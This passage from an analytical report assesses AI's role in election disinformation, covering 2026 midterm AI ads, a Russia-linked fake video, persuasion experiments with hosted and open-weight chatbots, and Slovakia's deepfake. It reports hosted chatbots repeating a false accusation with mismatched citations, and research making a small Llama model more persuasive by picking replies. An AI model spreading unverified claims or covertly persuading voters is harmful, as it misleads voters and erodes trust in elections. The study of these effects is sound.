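The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks American political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the 2024 campaigns. By October 11, 2026, it had identified 220 such ads with more than $137 million behind them, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave a higher total. AI-made ads still accounted for only 2% to 3% of political ad spending, which had passed $7 billion by late October according to *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026).

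The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) draws on ads that researchers found by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and looking for signs of AI in ads they were already tracking. The researchers consider the result an undercount. It covers much more than deepfakes, since it includes ads that merely used AI in place of stock footage of a handshake. An ad by Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, was at the other extreme. It showed an AI-made version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a speech he never gave.

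Campaigns spent an average of more than $600,000 per ad. The ads show that AI-made political material can reach a great many voters when a campaign pays for the audience, which is harder for a covert operation to do. The count does not record which models the campaigns used.

Talarico was also the target of the most prominent foreign fake, a Russia-linked video accusing him of misconduct. Researchers attributed it to Storm-1516, a group also known as CopyCop, which in 2024 had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president. More than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account that had posted it. The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the claim when NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, asked about it. The AI Overview cited sources that did not mention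 the matter.

Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that AI has become a means of distributing content as well as making it. A new accusation creates what researchers call a data void, a period before anyone has published an authoritative rebuttal, when a chatbot may repeat the false claim. Brandt thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from this by accident. The chatbots were hosted services, so open weights played no part in how they spread the claim, regardless of which tool made the video.

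NewsGuard's test did not measure how many voters saw such answers. In a Pew survey cited in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. But AI search summaries also reach people who never open a chatbot. About two in five voters had received election details from these summaries, according to a survey by political consultants reported in *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

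Javaid (2026) concluded that AI-generated ads didn't sway voters, in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Experts in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) reached a similar conclusion, though they thought the real harm might be deeper divisions and lost trust. Both judgments were made after the election, without a comparison group. Republican sponsors had paid for 88% of the AI advertising counted by October 11, and their party lost both chambers of Congress, but it might have lost by more without the ads. Talarico won, but he might likewise have won by more without the fake video.

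### Whether AI can make distribution cheap too

A network of AI-run personas would be the most serious challenge to the third premise. In *Science* in January 2026, Daniel Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warned of "swarms" of AI agents that keep persistent identities, join online communities, adapt to replies and coordinate with each other. With such a swarm, an operator could build followings for thousands of accounts without employing thousands of people.

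Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower, told Xinhua that propagandists can also evade moderation by repeatedly making small changes to a post until some versions get past the platform's rules.

Operators have begun to automate some of this work. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese users who requested code to log in to several platforms automatically and manage interactions on them. One of their work reports discussed building believable everyday personas on Facebook, having the accounts interact, and keeping backups in case the platform removed some. Yet most of their posts drew little or no engagement. They used ChatGPT even though Chinese open-weight models were freely available, and OpenAI could not say why.

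A Cambodian romance scam in OpenAI's February report used an AI persona that came closer to working. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist talked to Indonesian men before people took over the conversation, and the scam probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month. So an AI persona can hold a stranger's attention in an ordinary commercial fraud. But these scammers, too, had to pay to reach their audience, through social media advertisements.

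If swarms become effective, open weights would probably matter more for running them than for writing articles, because a hosted provider could easily notice thousands of personas in constant conversation and silence many of them with one ban. In the cases described here, nobody has shown a self-hosted swarm building a large genuine audience.

Another objection is that total reach may be the wrong measure. A few hundred votes can decide a close local race, and a message from a trusted friend may matter more than thousands of passing views. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording appeared in which opposition leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argued in 2024 that commentators had focused too much on the deepfake and too little on its context, including politicians who were willing to spread such material and low trust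 in institutions.

Events after the midterms fit that view. In Open Measures' *After the Vote*, Jared Holt reports that thousands of accounts presented real power cuts and machine faults as a plot against Republican voters. The rumours subsided sharply after President Trump told *The New York Times* that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. He later shared posts questioning the vote, but they did not spread widely. Rumours had been plentiful without deepfakes, and their spread apparently depended more on a political leader's reaction than on their volume.

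If the effect of disinformation depends mostly on setting and trust, extra content from open-weight models adds little in most places, but a well-placed fake could do harm where people are already inclined to believe it, even if few people see it.

### Controls that work whatever the model

Platforms can remove an influence operation without knowing which model it used, because they look for deceptive behaviour. In the "No Bell" operation, Facebook's records showed that some administrators of supposedly African news pages were in Russia, and that one page, "Kenya Watchtower", had once been called "Farmtown5". Meta banned the pages and gave OpenAI the lead that prompted OpenAI's investigation. In 2024 Meta told reporters that AI had not reduced its ability to disrupt such networks. Platforms can still be slow to respond, as they were on the Talarico video's first day.

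Telephone rules also apply regardless of which AI model is used. In February 2024, after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-made voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law, so callers generally need the recipient's consent. It later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, which would have been illegal with a human impersonator too. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in 2025.

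Bode and Groome report that no federal law specifically governs AI in elections. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules for AI and said its existing ban on fraudulently impersonating candidates applied to any technology.

Many states have passed deepfake laws, with mixed results in court. California adopted two in 2024, and Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, challenged them. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down both. One required large platforms to block or label deceptive election material, which conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. The other restricted people from distributing such material, which violated the First Amendment. In Minnesota, a different judge refused in January 2025 to suspend a state ban while Kohls and a state legislator challenged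 it. She found that Kohls lacked standing and that the legislator had waited too long, so her decision did not settle whether the ban was constitutional.

Laws that only require a label restrict less speech, but their coverage is uneven. In September 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project found no AI disclaimer on 69% of the ads it had identified. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute many of the missing disclaimers to differences between state rules. The ads came mostly from domestic campaigns and political groups, which a state can identify and penalise far more easily than it can a covert operator in Moscow.

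## Effects on opinion, votes and trust

Material that reaches voters can change their beliefs or votes, change what they talk about, or make them doubt genuine evidence. Researchers have tested the effect on beliefs most thoroughly, usually by surveying paid participants. Effects on votes are harder to study because ballots are secret and many things happen at once in a campaign.

### AI-written propaganda

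Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, tested whether GPT-3, an early hosted language model, could write as persuasively as working propagandists. They took six articles from covert campaigns, probably Iranian or Russian, including one claiming that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. They gave GPT-3 each article's main point and some examples of the style, and had it write three new versions. In December 2021 they showed each of 8,221 American adults articles on two of the six topics and asked whether they agreed with the claims. For comparison, they used participants' answers on the four topics they had not been shown articles about.

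Among participants who read nothing on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the claim. Agreement rose to 47.4% among those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% among those who read GPT-3's version. The difference between the two versions was no longer statistically significant once the researchers discarded two of the 18 AI articles, which had missed the point. When the researchers wrote better prompts and counted only the best of the three articles on each topic, agreement with GPT-3's version reached 52.7%. That figure overstates how persuasive GPT-3 would be in practice, because the researchers chose the best articles by how participants had responded, which a propagandist would not know before publishing.

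GPT-3 is obsolete, and later models write better. But an AI that matches human propagandists mainly saves them work, as the DCWeekly test also suggested.

### Chatbots that argue with voters

Unlike a propaganda article, AI can also hold a conversation. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates during real election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American experiment had 2,306 participants, and the effect was stronger on people who had opposed the chatbot's candidate, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. The chatbot moved opinion by nearly four points on a 100-point scale after about six minutes, Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions*. This is more than a typical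 video advert achieves, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. A four-point move on a preference scale does not mean that 4% of voters switched sides.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports a larger set of experiments, in which almost 77,000 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, some open-weight and some hosted. A 200-word message from a leading hosted model moved opinion by roughly seven points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by roughly ten. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, so the benefit of conversation may depend on how researchers set it up.

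The most persuasive chatbots used many factual claims in their replies. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added only about 0.4 points to the persuasive effect.

Unlike these two studies, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against skilled human persuaders, using text chats about British policy. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

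| Persuader | Average change in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 of 56 returned) | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In a separate test with real money, the AI raised more than three times as much for charity as the canvassers.

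AI has gone from being slightly less persuasive than human writers to being much more persuasive than humans in text conversations. But when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. All the AI persuaders named in the 2026 study were hosted models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini.

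### Small open-weight models after further training

The 2025 study has the most direct evidence on open weights. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making Meta's Llama 3.1 models more persuasive. Retraining the weights on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment made no significant difference. In the second method, Llama wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and another model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's effect from about six points to about nine, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

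A model that small can run on a laptop. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems and bypass developers' safeguards.

The experiment did not quite demonstrate this, though it is plausible. The model that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations. Llama's improvement therefore depended on a hosted model that OpenAI could have withdrawn. An operator could probably train an open-weight model to pick the replies instead, but would need a similar collection of conversations with measured changes of opinion.

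The hosted models also argued for the political positions the researchers gave them. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by almost 12 points without extra training for persuasion. Open-weight models let an operator work without depending on a provider, but by this measure they were no more persuasive than the best hosted models of the time. Larger open-weight models should do better than the 8-billion-parameter Llama, because among open-weight models that the researchers had trained in the same way, each tenfold increase in computing power used for training added about 1.8 points.

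Removing a model's safeguards against making false claims may have less effect than expected. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The experiment tested arguments about policy, though, and an invented scandal about a candidate might have a different effect.

### Why a paid chat differs from a social media feed

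Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid. In the studies by Lin and colleagues, they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not carry over to real political settings. The British participants in 2025 could have stopped after two exchanges but averaged seven, so many seem to have found the conversation interesting. Still, they had set aside time for the survey. Someone scrolling through a feed can skip a political post in a second and has little reason to discuss tax policy with a stranger for 15 minutes.

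This difference can outweigh a large gain in persuasiveness. If a chatbot moves each person it talks to by ten points but talks to only one voter in a thousand, it moves average opinion by a hundredth of a point. Hackenburg and colleagues note in the 2026 study that the number of people who see a message varies far more than its effect on each person. The distribution bottleneck applies to persuasive chatbots too, unless people seek them out.

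A covert account posing as an ordinary voter would look odd if it answered every message instantly with 300 words of statistics. If it wrote like a person, it would probably lose the advantage that put AI ahead of the debaters, but it might still argue about as well as a champion debater, at little cost and in thousands of conversations at once. Self-hosting could help an operator keep such accounts running, but the experiments did not test whether strangers would talk to them.

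### Slovakia's fake recording

People who think a deepfake has already decided an election usually point to a clip about vote-rigging released two days before Slovakia's election on 30 September 2023. It supposedly recorded Michal Šimečka, who led the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, talking to the journalist Monika Tódová. Both said it was fake. The clip circulated on social networks and in chain emails, and tens of thousands of people heard it (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023, *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*). Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister and Supreme Court president, posted a link to it on his Telegram channel, which had more than 10,000 followers.

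The timing made the clip harder to rebut, because Slovak law bars the media from discussing election developments during a "silence period" before the vote. Exit polls put Šimečka ahead, but Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, won. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) stated outright that the altered recording had swung the election.

*Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) offers other explanations. Fico's supporters tended to distrust pollsters and may have refused to answer them, in which case polls would have understated his support. Pro-Kremlin websites had been trying to influence Slovak opinion since at least 2010. Almost four in five Slovaks saw Russia as a traditional Slavic brother, and many had tired of supporting Ukraine. The previous government had collapsed after months of infighting, and only 18% of Slovaks trusted their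 government before the election. More than half already believed false stories about election manipulation.

The exit polls are weak evidence for the deepfake theory. Pollsters asked people how they had just voted, so the polls would already have included anyone whose vote the recording changed. A gap between the exit polls and the result more likely reflects who agreed to answer.

The margin of victory is also hard to explain with one clip. Fico's party finished about five percentage points ahead, or nearly 150,000 votes. If tens of thousands of people heard the recording, a very large share of them would have had to switch from Šimečka to Fico to produce that margin. That audience figure may be too low, because nobody can fully count the people who heard the clip through private messages.

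None of this rules out an effect from the recording. *Beyond the deepfake hype* points mostly to long-standing conditions, which show why Fico was popular but not what happened in the last two days. The recording may have kept some of Šimečka's supporters at home or hardened the views of people who already suspected fraud. De Nadal and Jančárik take the danger of deepfakes seriously, especially on encrypted apps and when politicians share fakes as genuine.

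The case provides little evidence about open weights. According to IPI's *Deepfake audio of Dennik N journalist offers worrying example of AI abuse*, it was almost impossible to identify with certainty who first spread the clip. Without knowing who made the clip, investigators have little chance of finding out whether its maker used an open-weight voice model or a hosted service.

### The intelligence finding on 2024

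American intelligence agencies found no evidence that a foreign adversary had successfully interfered in the 2024 presidential election, according to anonymous sources who knew the classified assessment (Matishak, *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*, September 2026). Russia, Iran and China all ran influence campaigns. Russia's was the most significant and aimed to help Donald Trump.

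The agencies' public report on the 2020 election used "interference" for attacks on the technical side of voting, such as registration or counting, and "influence" for broader attempts to sway an election. If the new assessment uses the words in the same way, this finding shows that nobody tampered with the vote but leaves open whether propaganda changed anyone's mind.

Officials also told congressional staff that AI tools had brought a wider variety of groups into influence campaigns, including Hezbollah and others with fewer resources. That fits the prediction that cheaper tools would attract new operators. Matishak does not say which tools the groups used, so the officials' account is not specific evidence about open-weight models.

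### Changing what people talk about

Propaganda may succeed without changing many beliefs, through what political scientists call agenda setting. If many people discuss a false story, journalists may cover it and politicians may conclude that their supporters care about it.

Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026), in *State-sponsored agenda setting*, measured this effect for CopyCop, which they call Storm-1516. They chose 11 invented stories from July 2023 to December 2024 about luxury purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife. These stories were easy to track because hardly anyone had used words such as "Bugatti" or "Cartier" in posts about Zelenskyy before the stories appeared, and such words were difficult to avoid when discussing them. The researchers counted all posts on X that mentioned the couple, then calculated what share also contained a story's keywords in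 each of the four weeks before its release, the week after it and the next four weeks.

The share rose from almost zero to an average of 7.6% in the first week, then fell to about 1% in the second. The researchers round the 7.6% to 8% in an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. Google searches followed a similar pattern, which suggests that real people were curious about the stories.

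Keyword counts include posts that mock or debunk a story, so Warren and colleagues had a language model classify 40,000 posts about the couple. Posts that accused Zelenskyy of corruption rose from 10% to 17% in the week of a release, while fact-checks made up only 0.3% of posts over the whole period. The increase was gone a week later. Averaged over the full 18 months, the increase amounted to roughly one extra accusation in every hundred posts about Zelenskyy.

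This is some of the best evidence that an influence operation can reach beyond its own accounts. However, other news that coincided with a release could explain some of the 11 increases, though probably not all of them. The study also measured discussion of a foreign leader on one platform and did not test whether anyone changed their vote. At least one prominent politician, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, linked to a story about Zelenskyy's supposed yachts while arguing against aid to Ukraine.

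Paid influencers probably contributed more to this success than AI did. Viginum, the French agency that investigates foreign disinformation, examined 77 Storm-1516 stories and found that influencers with large followings did the most to spread them. It did not find widespread use of bot networks. AI helped fill the fake news sites that carried some of the stories, and NewsGuard reports that the operation also uses AI personas and forged documents. But Warren and colleagues did not compare stories made with and without AI. One of the 11, about a villa in Egypt, was already circulating in August 2023, before DCWeekly began publishing AI-written articles.

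The evidence that CopyCop self-hosted altered Llama models comes mostly from 2025, after the study period ended. Open weights may have helped with some of the later stories in the sample, but the study does not show that they did. An operator can pay an influencer to post a false story regardless of which model wrote it.

### Doubting what is real

In India, a politician claimed that an audio clip in which he criticised his own party was a deepfake, although independent fact-checkers found it authentic, according to the Munich Security Conference (2024). Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno (2024) ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test how much politicians benefit from falsely dismissing real evidence as fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend.

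Participants saw reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians involved. Some responses falsely called the story fake news or a deepfake. When participants had only read about the scandal, these denials raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did, including among people from the other party. The denials mostly failed when participants had seen video of the politician's behaviour, and they did not reduce general trust in the media.

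The dividend therefore appeared mainly for written stories, where it depended least on AI. Politicians called such stories fake long before deepfakes existed. The dividend was largely absent for video, where deepfakes ought to make denial more believable. This result may not last, because the study took place before realistic AI video became common. Viewers who now see such videos every week may be more willing to believe that a genuine one is fake.

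In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026), Nate Persily of Stanford said he worried more about bad actors dismissing real material as fake than about AI-made media duping people. Sarah Kreps of Cornell added that constant vigilance is tiring and can lead people to assume that content is fake until someone proves otherwise. These are informed opinions, not measurements of how often either happens.

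Opinion polls have a similar limitation, because they measured what people feared before the 2024 US election. In late 2023, 58% of American adults told AP-NORC that they expected AI to increase the spread of false information during the election. The following spring, 78% told Elon University that abuse of AI was likely to affect the outcome. In a Pew survey published that September, 57% were very or extremely concerned about people using AI to spread fake information about the candidates. The Munich Security Conference, which compared election results with earlier polling, saw no clear sign by October 2024 that AI had swung any election.

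Such worry can itself do harm if it makes voters dismiss reliable evidence. But news coverage of deepfakes, warnings from officials and experience with hosted image generators all add to it, and a politician who calls a recording a deepfake does not have to say which model supposedly made it.

For now, open-weight models do little to help politicians dismiss real clips as fake, because hosted models and older editing tools already make that excuse believable. Open weights could matter more if hosted services reliably marked all their output and could confirm whether they had made a particular clip, but they do not yet mark it that consistently. If they did, a politician could still blame an unmarked, self-hosted model, and no company's records could disprove the claim.
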